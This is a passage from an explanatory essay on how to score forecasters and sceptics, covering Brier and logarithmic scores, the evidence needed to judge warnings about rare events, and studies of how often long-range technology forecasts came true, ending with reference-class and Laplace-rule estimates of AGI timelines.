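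If the Brier score used the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 70% could expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating. A doubter who believed 30% would do best by saying "never". With the squared gap, exaggerating worsens the expected score for both. Brier thought that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would learn from a little experience that "he is fooling nobody but himself".

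### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A bad Brier score can come from poor calibration, from an inability to tell claims apart or from questions that were hard for everyone. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives his formula:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of claims given that probability that came true. In spite of the name, lower is better, and a perfectly calibrated person has a reliability of 0.
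- Resolution is the average squared gap between the share that came true in each group and the overall base rate. Higher is better. Anyone who gives every claim the same probability has a resolution of 0.
- Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, here 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. It depends only on the events. It is also the score for quoting the base rate every time, so it is the natural benchmark.

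So far nobody in the example has any resolution. Now suppose that 25 of the 100 claims belong to a field where 80% come true, and the other 75 belong to fields where a third do. The first group produces 20 successes and the second 25, so the total is still 45. A selective sceptic who has noticed the difference gives claims in the first field an 80% chance and the others 33%.

| | Says | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
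|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90% to all | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.45 |
| Blanket sceptic | 5% to all | 0.16 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.41 |
| Base-rate forecaster | 45% to all | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| Selective sceptic | 80% to 25 claims, 33% to 75 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.2475 | 0.207 |

The selective sceptic thinks that three-quarters of the claims will probably fail, and she gets the best score of the four. Doubting a claim gains or loses points just as believing one does. She beats the base-rate forecaster only because she knows which claims to doubt more and which to doubt less.

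A forecaster who knows which events are more likely can still score badly if her stated probabilities are too extreme. Siegert describes a hypothetical forecaster who faces six equally common kinds of event, with true chances from 5% to 55%. The forecaster states the exact chance for five of them but says 100% whenever the chance is 55%. Her reliability penalty is then larger than her resolution, so she does worse than someone who says 30% every time. Similarly, if the selective sceptic picked out the better field correctly but said 95% and 10% instead of 80% and 33%, she would score 0.253 and lose to the base-rate forecaster, who knows less than she does.

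### How much evidence rare events need

Many disputed warnings concern unlikely events, for which the Brier score can mislead. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for a risk that is really 10%. Their expected scores are 0.10 and 0.1125 respectively, and lower is better, so the forecast that denies the risk scores better. Most people would prefer the forecaster who saw the risk but put it somewhat too high. This mismatch arises because the Brier score uses the difference between two probabilities, whereas for small risks people tend to care about the ratio.

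In Scott Alexander's example of a volcanic island, a cultist who puts the chance of an eruption at 0% gets a worse Brier score on average than a vulcanologist who correctly puts it at 0.1%, but the difference is only one millionth of a point.

The usual alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the two scores. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, and anyone who gave 0% to an earthquake that then happens scores minus infinity. In the same way, a single eruption would permanently ruin the cult's record.

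A shortage of events is a bigger problem, and changing the score doesn't fix it. Suppose somebody issues warnings and gives each a 5% chance of coming true, while a sceptic thinks the real chance is 1%. The probability that a given warning doesn't come true is 99% if the sceptic is right and 95% if the warner is, so that outcome favours the sceptic by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. If the warnings are independent, these ratios multiply, and ten warnings that don't come true favour the sceptic by only about 1.5 to 1.

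If a warner puts the chance of an event at 5% for each warning and a sceptic puts it at 1%, about 73 warnings in a row must pass without an event before the evidence favours the sceptic by 20 to 1, since (0.99/0.95)⁷³ is about 20. At one warning a year, that would take about 73 years. Even if the sceptic is right, the chance of 73 warnings passing without an event is less than half. A single event favours the warner by 5 to 1, which cancels the evidence from about 39 warnings without one.

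Confident forecasts are much easier to refute. If the warner had claimed 50% each time, five warnings with no event would have been enough for the evidence against her to pass 20 to 1. If she had claimed 90%, two would have been enough. So a few failures can be strong evidence against forecasters who were nearly certain, but almost no evidence against those who said 5%. Human survival to 2036 would likewise be weak evidence about Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, since it would favour a person who said 1% over a person who said 10% by only 1.1 to 1.

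Blanket scepticism is also easy to refute where claims often come true. If nine out of twenty independent claims come true, that result is nearly a million times as likely under a 45% base rate as under a 5% one.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it would take to tell forecasters apart, under the generous assumptions that every election is independent and nobody's skill changes. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who tosses a coin. Separating two good forecasters takes even longer. If the favourite's true chance is 89%, a forecaster who says so needs 2,588 years to reliably outscore a rival who says 85%.

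### What spoils an assessment

These calculations only work if somebody wrote down clear claims with probabilities and later checked them fairly, which rarely happens. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) lists seven obstacles he met when trying to learn from old forecasts, and most of them also make it harder to score sceptics.

The most basic obstacle to checking a forecast is vague wording. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another forecast from the same year predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and enthusiasts and sceptics could disagree about whether a chess computer counts. Precise claims can be hard to check too. A 1980 forecast predicted that 400 cities would have more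 than a million people in 2000, but the researchers who tried to check it could find figures only for other years and had to guess.

Sceptics leave out probabilities as often as forecasters do. "I'll believe it when I see it" is compatible with almost any probability below certainty.

A good score also means little without a baseline. Someone can be perfectly calibrated by giving a 50% chance of heads to every toss of a fair coin, or can get nearly everything right by making safe predictions, such as that world population will still be above five billion in ten years. Comparing people on the same questions provides a baseline. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) does this for users of a forecasting site, who could otherwise improve their Brier scores by choosing easy questions. It takes each user's score on a question, subtracts the average score for that question, and divides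 the result by the spread of the scores. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used random guessing as a baseline when he tested political experts. He gave each question a fixed set of answers, so he knew how often a random guess would be right.

When many questions share one cause, a single lucky guess can produce a brilliant record. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine someone in 2023 answering a long list of questions about American politics in 2025. The way to rank first is to guess who will win the presidential election and answer everything else as if that guess were certain to be right. This works half the time. An enthusiast who answers fifty questions about AI on the assumption that progress will be fast is making much the same bet, and so is a sceptic who assumes that it will stall.

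Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for how much this matters. With N questions in each of T independent rounds, a variance of σ² for each result and a correlation of ρ between results in the same round, the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

Adding questions shrinks the first term but does not change the second. If the correlation is only 0.2, 100 claims from a single round provide about as much information as five independent ones.

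Forecasts that aren't yet due can also distort the record. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set that researchers had limited to questions settled by January 2024. The answer had to be yes, because nobody could have known by then that it was no. Similarly, someone who checks a list of forecasts for 2040 today can count those that have already come true but can't count any failures until 2040, which makes the enthusiast look better than she should. A sceptic who marks everything that hasn't happened yet as a failure makes the opposite mistake. It can take decades for all the forecasts to come due. Tetlock asked his experts about periods of up to 25 years, but when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

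Self-grading can reverse a result. Suppose that 20 of the 100 claims are arguable, ten among the 45 successes and ten among the failures. The enthusiast counts all 20 as true and gets 55 successes, which gives her a better score than the blanket sceptic, 0.37 against 0.50. The sceptic counts all 20 as false and gets 35 successes, which gives him the better score, 0.32 against 0.53. Each wins on their own marking without lying. Independent judges help, but the eight who marked the 1967 list differed greatly over how many of its forecasts had come true. Often nobody marks the forecasts at all. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind even the most prominent long-range studies never went back to check them, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

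A warning can also change the outcome. If somebody warns that criminals will shut down hospitals through a software flaw, and the hospitals then fix it, the warning counts as a false alarm even though it prevented the attack. Forecasts of good news can have the same problem. Grimmer and colleagues cite evidence that telling people a candidate will probably win can keep some of that candidate's voters at home. One answer is to make the forecast conditional ("if hospitals don't fix this by June, there is a 30% chance of an attack by December") and cancel it if the hospitals fix the flaw. This is fair to the forecaster, but it leaves fewer forecasts to score.

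Muehlhauser's other two obstacles limit what anyone can learn from a good record. Unless a study assigned methods to forecasters at random, it is hard to know why some of them did better. Skill also may not carry over from one subject to another. Tetlock asked forecasters whether a legislative majority would survive the next two elections, and someone who answers such questions well may be bad at forecasting battery technology.

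### Scoring a sceptic who gives no numbers

Most sceptics never state a probability, and few people ask them to. Someone can still score them by first making their claims specific enough to test. For example, Marcus's doubt about humanoid home robots in 2026 has a subject and a year but still needs a threshold.

1. Turn the doubt into an event that either happens by a date or doesn't. Marcus's forecast might become a low probability for "by the end of 2026, one company will have delivered 10,000 humanoid robots to paying households". The number is arbitrary, so the sceptic should help to choose it. Write separate claims for capability, price, adoption and social effect, since a person who doubts that families will buy the robots may fully expect them to work.

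2. Get a probability. Asking what odds the sceptic would accept often works better than asking for a percentage. The authors of the 1967 list called some of their less likely forecasts "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which Muehlhauser converts to between about 17% and 83%. If the sceptic won't answer, choose a generous range before the outcome is known and score both ends. Suppose that a sceptic called all 100 claims in the example "unlikely", and take that to mean anything from 10% to 35%. He would score between 0.37 and 0.26, so he would lose to the base-rate forecaster whatever he meant.

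3. Name the judges in advance. In a footnote on the Open Philanthropy site, Muehlhauser describes a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of low-energy nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. The wording is vague, but the question named two people to settle it and three physicists to vote if they disagreed. Forecasters then had to predict the judges as well as the physics, which is a reasonable price for being able to score the question at all.

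4. Ask about many claims, and let someone other than the sceptic choose them. Include some that the sceptic expects to come true, because otherwise there is no way to measure resolution. Put the same list to an enthusiast, and write down what a person who knew only the base rate would say.

5. On the due date, score every claim, including the embarrassing ones. Treat claims that share a cause as closer to one claim than to many, and use the logarithmic score as well if the events are rare.

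A sceptic who gives every claim about a 5% chance will have almost no resolution, but he may still score well. If only 5% of the claims come true, his Brier score is 0.0475, and nobody can beat that without telling which claims are more likely to come true. Whether blanket scepticism is sensible in a field therefore depends on how often forecasts in that field come true.

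## How often technology forecasts have come true

Few people have checked every item on a long list of old forecasts. Those who have report success rates from 3% to 76%, partly because some forecasters were better than others and partly because the people checking defined success very differently.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to forecasting, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the century ended. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports how a panel of eight experts rated the list. Each expert rated every forecast on a five-point scale of "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts were accurate, meaning that their average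 rating was "Okay" or better.

The judges gave their highest marks to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and television broadcast from satellites directly to homes. They gave their lowest marks to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based defences against ballistic missiles.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computing and communications were right, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field. He thinks this is because computers had been getting steadily more powerful and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could get many forecasts right by assuming that this would continue. Some other technologies, such as hibernation, had no similar trend.

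Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that a responsible person could be found to argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser considers a kinder reading, in which they meant only that most had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90% each. He doubts it because their 25 "less likely" forecasts went as high as 83%, so the main hundred must have been above that. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading.

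It is harder to say whether 45% is a good score because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same hundred innovations were.

### Four hundred long-range forecasts

The largest of these studies, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), covers much more than technology. Open Philanthropy picked 17 documents with forecasts reaching at least ten years ahead, including reports from the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome, and hired the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology to check them. Mullins's team dropped one document because it only repeated other people's forecasts, and extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16. They established what had happened for 435 of them. The statistics exclude 12 of these because their dates were wrong by more than 23 years, which leaves 423.

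A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's span on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. The successes in the report's tables add up to 152 out of 423 forecasts, or 36%. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37%. Demographic forecasts did best, at 41%, and economic ones worst, at 18%. The team also checked 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book and counted 12 successes (38%), a little below the judges' 45%.

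A success rate of 36% doesn't mean that the other 64% were hype. The tables give a date of occurrence for 236 of the 423 events, so more than half did happen at some point. Of the 271 failures, 84 were events that happened at the wrong time, and some of those came too early. Nine of the 12 forecasts that the team set aside were also about events that had come early. One 1964 forecast expected soldiers to have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been around since 1942. (The researchers suspected that they had misunderstood what the forecaster meant.)

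Mullins concludes that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. This is true only of events that happened, because the others have no date to compare with the forecast. If the 187 forecasts without such a date were included, far more forecasts would be too early than too late.

She also concludes that every forecasting method beats an uninformed guess, but her results don't show this for expert opinion. She estimated that picking dates at random would succeed 21% of the time, assuming each event was bound to happen within a 59-year period. Apart from expert opinion, the four methods with many forecasts scored between 31% and 49%, clearly better than guessing. Expert opinion scored 17%. It passed because she tested only whether a method was demonstrably worse than guessing, and with 58 forecasts the shortfall could have been due to chance. In another version of the test,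 which included the outliers, expert opinion scored 15% and was significantly worse than a guess.

The finding that trend analysis beats expert opinion is better supported, but it depends on very few documents. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 49% of the time, and half of those successes came from a single NASA report, in which 19 of 28 forecasts came true. In the other two documents that used the method, 19 of 50 did, or 38%, about the same as for computer models. Almost all of the expert forecasts came from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The comparison is therefore essentially between a few teams that extended trends and one panel of experts, and they were answering different questions. Trend analysis suits questions like the size of cities, where there is already a trend to extend, while RAND's panel was trying to predict when people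 would invent things.

### Whether distance matters

Mullins found no significant difference in reliability between forecasts of 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. However, her rule allows longer forecasts a wider margin of error. A ten-year forecast has to be correct to within a seven-year window, while a thirty-year forecast has a nineteen-year window. Her appendix gives the chance that a random guess succeeds at each length, so readers can adjust for this difference.

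| Length of forecast | Successes | Success rate | Random guess, average for that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 42 of 124 | 34% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 252 | 37% | 31% |

The averages in the last column assume that forecasts were spread evenly over each range, up to 36 years. Even so, the ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, while the longest ones barely beat it. Forecasts do seem to do worse relative to guessing the further ahead they look, though this isn't visible in the raw success rates.

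This fits better with earlier work on technology forecasts that some of the same people did for the US Defense Department, when the consultancy was called the Tauri Group. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected its accuracy. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38 to 39% of these forecasts succeeded when they looked up to ten years ahead, against 14% when they looked eleven years or more ahead.

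The two studies may have found different rates for long forecasts, 14% and about 36%, because they used different documents. Open Philanthropy picked its documents partly for their analytical rigour, so they were probably better than average. The 30% rule can't explain the difference, because both studies used it. The later study's wider range of subjects can't explain it either, since its technology forecasts scored 37%.

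The studies also disagree about experts. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and that quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In the 2018 data, only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts (33%) came true at any time, compared with 52 of the 78 that extended a measured trend (67%). The developments that the expert panel predicted correctly tended to arrive about six years earlier than it had forecast. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one document, so neither result supports much of a conclusion about experts in general.

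### Army scientists and science-fiction writers

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much higher accuracy. They collected 81 forecasts about the technology of ground warfare in 2020 from five sets of publications of the 1990s, one of which was an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists marked the forecasts in their own fields and could give partial credit. For example, most of them gave half a mark to the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. The overall accuracy was about 76%, the figure Karnofsky (2022) quotes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

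The rules help to explain this. A forecast counted as entirely true if anybody in any technologically advanced country had successfully tested a working system, put one on sale or started using one experimentally, even if no army had adopted it. Kott and Perconti reasonably wanted to judge the technology separately from the politics, since armies often wait for a war before they buy new weapons. But the 76% therefore measures technical capability, the easiest of the four kinds of claim to fulfil. They also excluded any statement too vague to mark. On the other hand, the scientists marked the forecasts about two years before the deadline, so some that they marked as failures may have come true in time.

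Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had a stake in the question because he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply is that nobody can predict the long run. He wanted to check forecasters who hadn't become famous for being right, so he chose the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored hundreds of predictions in eight weeks. Karnofsky looked only at predictions for thirty or more years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half of theirs right, and Heinlein about 35%.

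Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents and look at photographs on their phone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein correctly predicted that nobody would have invented time travel. Clarke predicted in 1964 that a person would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by 1983.

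Arb graded each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on) to allow for easy ones like that. Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive because so many of his successes were detailed and far from obvious. He thought Clarke's was less impressive and called Heinlein's bad. These judgements were made with hindsight, though, and it is hard to know now how strange a phone with a screen would have sounded in 1964. A reader of Karnofsky's essay also suspected that the choice of writers was less neutral than it looked, because a writer whose predictions soon seemed ridiculous might never have become one of the Big Three.

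### Why graders disagree

The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions were right. The figure comes from a tally of 147 predictions, which counts 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that they were a year or two out. Dan Luu graded the Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support the claim. He found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate were correct, or 7%.

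Luu gave credit only if a prediction was true as written and on time. Kurzweil expected telephones that translated between languages, and robotic legs that let paraplegic people walk, in the early 2000s. Luu marked the prediction about legs wrong, despite the existence of prototypes, because hardly anybody had them even in 2022. He judged other well-known futurists by the same standard and credited 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions and 10% of the writer Patrick Dixon's.

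Luu's strict grading can't fully explain the futurists' low scores, because he gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 50% for a set of predictions about computing. Luu thinks Yegge did better because he knew his subject in detail, whereas the futurists applied a few big ideas to everything. That seems plausible, but Luu picked Yegge because he remembered Yegge's predictions as accurate. Yegge was also mostly predicting the next five to ten years in his own field, which is easier than describing the whole world in 2019.

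Volunteers have also marked Kurzweil's predictions. According to Karnofsky, they judged his 1999 predictions about 2009 to be true or weakly true about as often as false or weakly false. His predictions about 2019 did much worse, with 52% judged outright false. About 12% of the marks for 2019 were "true". Luu objected that this was a share of the marks, and that volunteers had chosen which predictions to mark. When he averaged the marks for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true", so the same marks can reasonably give either 12% or 3%.

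Much of the disagreement is about how to count near misses and ambiguous predictions. Suppose a list of 100 predictions contains 35 clear successes, 50 clear failures and 15 that are near misses or ambiguous. A strict grader counts only the clear successes and gets 35%. A generous one counts the 15 as successes too and gets 50%. Someone who leaves them out gets 35 out of 85, or 41%. Luu complained that Karnofsky used the third method to calculate success rates for the science-fiction writers. Luu would have left out the truly ambiguous predictions but counted the near misses as failures, which would lower all three writers' scores.

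Graders also disagree about what the forecaster was predicting. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel was much less than fifty years away. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay thought this was obviously right, since Sputnik went up eight years later. Arb had marked it wrong because the original article describes a couple discussing retirement on the Moon, so Heinlein seems to have meant travel for ordinary people. Arb first accepted Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, then changed the mark to ambiguous after the same commenter objected. The commenter still thought the prediction should have been marked a complete miss.

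Whether a forecast counts as correct depends on its wording and on how much error in the date is allowed. Under the rules Mullins used, a prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a prediction that they would be commonplace by then failed. By her calculation, a random guess succeeds 1.6% of the time if it has to get the exact year, 21% with the 30% margin, and 60% if the event can come at any time up to twice the length of the forecast.

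### Solar power, where the forecasts were too low

Most of the failed forecasts on these lists were for things that never arrived or arrived late, but forecasts of solar power costs were too pessimistic. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from large computer models used to study climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and all the projections were below 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year.

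A system that cost $100 in 2010 would cost $77 in 2020 if costs fell at the average projected rate, $54 if they fell 6% a year, and $20 if they fell 15% a year.

Many of the models relied on cautious assumptions. They limited how quickly solar could grow, and some set a minimum cost, which the real cost later fell below. Official projections of solar installations were also too cautious. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed new installations roughly levelling off, but they kept rising. The agency says that its scenarios explore the effects of stated policies and aren't forecasts. That is a fair defence of any one scenario, but governments and investors used them as forecasts, and they were repeatedly too low.

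Way and colleagues preferred a simpler method, which assumes that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. They checked this kind of forecast against the history of more than 50 technologies. It works for the same reason that Albright said the computing forecasts succeeded. There was already a long trend, and the forecaster needed a strong reason to expect it to stop. With solar, the people who expected the trend to stop were making the bold prediction.

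Solar alone can't show that forecasts are generally too low, especially since it is famous for being such a surprise. Hydrogen and carbon capture have mostly fallen short of forecasts. But solar does show that a cautious projection from a respected institution can be wrong by as much as a futurist's fanciful prediction, and people rarely include such projections in lists of failed predictions.

### What base rate a sceptic can use

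A sceptic who wants a base rate has to decide which kind of claim to doubt. The rates below are starting points for the kinds that people have checked.

| Claim | Share that came true | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An event in a serious long-range report will happen at about the stated time | About a third | Mullins |
| The same event will happen at some time | More than half | Mullins |
| An economic forecast for ten or more years ahead will be right | Nearly one in five | Mullins |
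| A new invention will arrive when a panel of experts says, decades ahead | About one in six | Mullins |
| A computing or communications technology will arrive within about thirty years | About 80% | Albright |
| A military technology will work somewhere within 20 to 30 years | About three-quarters | Kott and Perconti |
| A futurist's prediction will come true exactly as written | 3 to 10% | Luu |

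If all we know about a forecast is that it has a date and comes from a serious source, a one-in-three chance of coming true is a reasonable starting estimate. Giving it a 5% chance is far too sceptical. Only the last row of the table comes close to supporting 5%, and it covers just a few celebrity futurists, judged by one strict marker. Nothing in the table supports the 90% or more that Kahn and Wiener seem to have had in mind.

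The sceptic should then raise the probability if the forecast extends a trend that has already lasted for years, or is only that something will be technically possible. The sceptic should lower it if the forecast gives an exact date or an economic total, or depends on an invention that nobody yet knows how to make. A forecast that a technology will be in everyday use should also get a lower probability than a forecast that it will exist, since it has to exist before people can use it. How much lower is hard to say, because none of these studies scored both kinds of forecast for the same technologies.

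These rates are less reliable than the number of forecasts suggests, because the 423 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. Most came from a handful of organisations in the 1960s and 1970s, many were about the year 2000, and all depended on the same few decades of history.

None of these rates applies to claims that something will not happen by a certain date, because the 423 forecasts included none of that kind. The best evidence on such claims is a small study of mental health care that Kott and Perconti describe. In 1981 the study predicted that nine of 18 possible developments would happen within thirty years and that the other nine wouldn't. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Answering "no" to all 18 would have been more accurate only if at least 14 of the developments had not happened.

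## What failed predictions say about the next one

Critics of a new forecast usually cite one or two failed forecasts rather than a base rate. Ioan Marc Jones, for example, answered Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction by citing Bill Gates's promise about spam and Elon Musk's prediction about Mars. How much evidence those failures provide about Hubinger's estimate depends on what the forecasts have in common and how confident each forecaster was.

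### What a failure counts against

Musk's missed deadline for a man on Mars could count against his judgement of dates, the method he used, forecasts about space travel generally, or the idea that a rocket can carry people to Mars at all. It counts heavily against his dates. It is almost no evidence about whether the journey is possible, since nobody would be on Mars today whether the trip is impossible or just takes longer to achieve and costs more than Musk thought.

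Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, a failed prediction counts against an idea only if the idea made success more likely than its rivals did. Lewis Strauss's prediction that electricity would be "too cheap to meter" therefore counts against people who forecast its price from the cost of fuel alone, but not against the physicists who said reactors would work.

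Gates's mistake about spam counts against Hubinger's forecast only if the two forecasts share a cause of error. Both men come from the technology industry, where people may well overestimate how fast things will happen. But that kind of error would mean only that the danger will come later than Hubinger forecast. Gates was also promising to solve a problem, while Hubinger was warning of one. Gates's mistake is therefore a reason to push Hubinger's date back a little, but it justifies little else.

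Sceptics also tend to say that "they" have predicted this before, which treats many people as one forecaster. If a different pundit each year for twenty years had predicted that Fidel Castro would die that year, at least nineteen would have been wrong, because he could die only once. He would still have been certain to die eventually. A failed prediction discredits the pundit who made it, but it discredits the next pundit only if he reasons in the same way.

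### Choosing the past cases

A more careful sceptic puts the new forecast in a reference class and asks how often claims of that kind came true, but every forecast belongs to many classes.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a study for Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He started with how likely a project of this kind is to succeed in its first year, then adjusted for the years of failure since 1956, when researchers founded the field at a conference at Dartmouth College. He deliberately ignored how AI works and how well it was going. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the class of projects AGI is compared with. The 2036 figures for conjectures and for technologies that transform work come from applying his formula to his first-year estimates.

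| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, optimistic reading | 1 in 50 | 12% |
| The same, cautious reading | 1 in 300 | 4% |
| The same, lowest reading he could defend | 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 8% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6% |

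Davidson considered the ambitious technologies the most relevant class, but he had only 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. He also knew that a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. The conjectures had the best data, but he thought they were the least relevant, because proving a theorem isn't much like building a machine that can do everything.

Estimates of the chance that AGI wipes people out vary even more. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) gives starting estimates for extinction by 2070 from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on the choice of reference classes and how they are combined. Past predictions of human extinction are useless as a reference class here. All of them have failed, but if one had come true, nobody would be alive to count it.

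*Model Combination and Adjustment* discusses "reference class tennis", in which each side of an argument proposes a different reference class. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who complained that everyone who uses the method seems to arrive at a different class and a different answer. *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who suggested looking at several classes and thought the Oxford researcher Bent Flyvbjerg would suggest the same. If the classes' statistics agree, the estimate is probably about right, and if they don't, it needs more thought.

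*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes such probabilities as speculation dressed up as measurement. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities let people track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. Such a track record is useful, but nobody can build one on extinction, and estimates of that risk ranging from one in 10,000 to one in six are too far apart to guide policy. They are still evidence against claims that the past shows the risk to be zero, or that doom is more likely than not.

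### A chance that stays the same

Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every value from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Under his rule of succession, after n years without the event, the chance that it happens the next year is 1/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one year with the event and one year without it to the record, then taking the share of years in which it happened.

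If nobody has built AGI in the 70 years since 1956, which some people now dispute, Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance (about 1.4%) that somebody will build it in the next year, and about a 12% chance over the next ten years. This may seem surprisingly high to someone who thinks 70 years of failure practically prove AGI impossible.

The rule has serious faults, though. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), it would have put the Dartmouth researchers' chance of building AGI at 50% in their first year and 91% within ten.

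The answers Laplace's rule gives also depend on how time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at a third. Her assistant counts ten one-year trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that avoids this problem: after T years without the event, the chance of seeing it in the next t years is t/(T + t). This gives 50% for the earthquake and, after 70 years without AGI, 12.5% for AGI within ten years. They warn that the formula still does badly when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

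Davidson's refinement addresses that by letting the forecaster choose the first-year chance. If it is 1/N, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n). (The forecaster also chooses how firmly to hold the initial view, but this matters much less.) With Davidson's preferred first-year chance of 1 in 300, 70 failed years reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 370, a drop of less than a fifth. Under Laplace's rule, the same 70 years reduce it from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72.

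The less someone expected early success, the less they learn from its absence. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against building it by 2036. Within his model, anyone who gave AGI by 2036 less than about a 5% chance must have expected from the outset that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. They may have had good reasons for such a low estimate, but 70 years of failure can't be the main one.

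All these versions ignore whether anyone is making progress. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that the rule treats the trials as independent, although improving technology presumably makes each year's chance higher than the last. Davidson partly allowed for this by counting trials in researchers' work or computing power, both of which were growing quickly. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he counted researchers' work and to 15% when he counted computing power. He still left out how close AI had come to the goal. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. After five years of rapid progress, it may well make them too low.

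### A search that runs out of places to look

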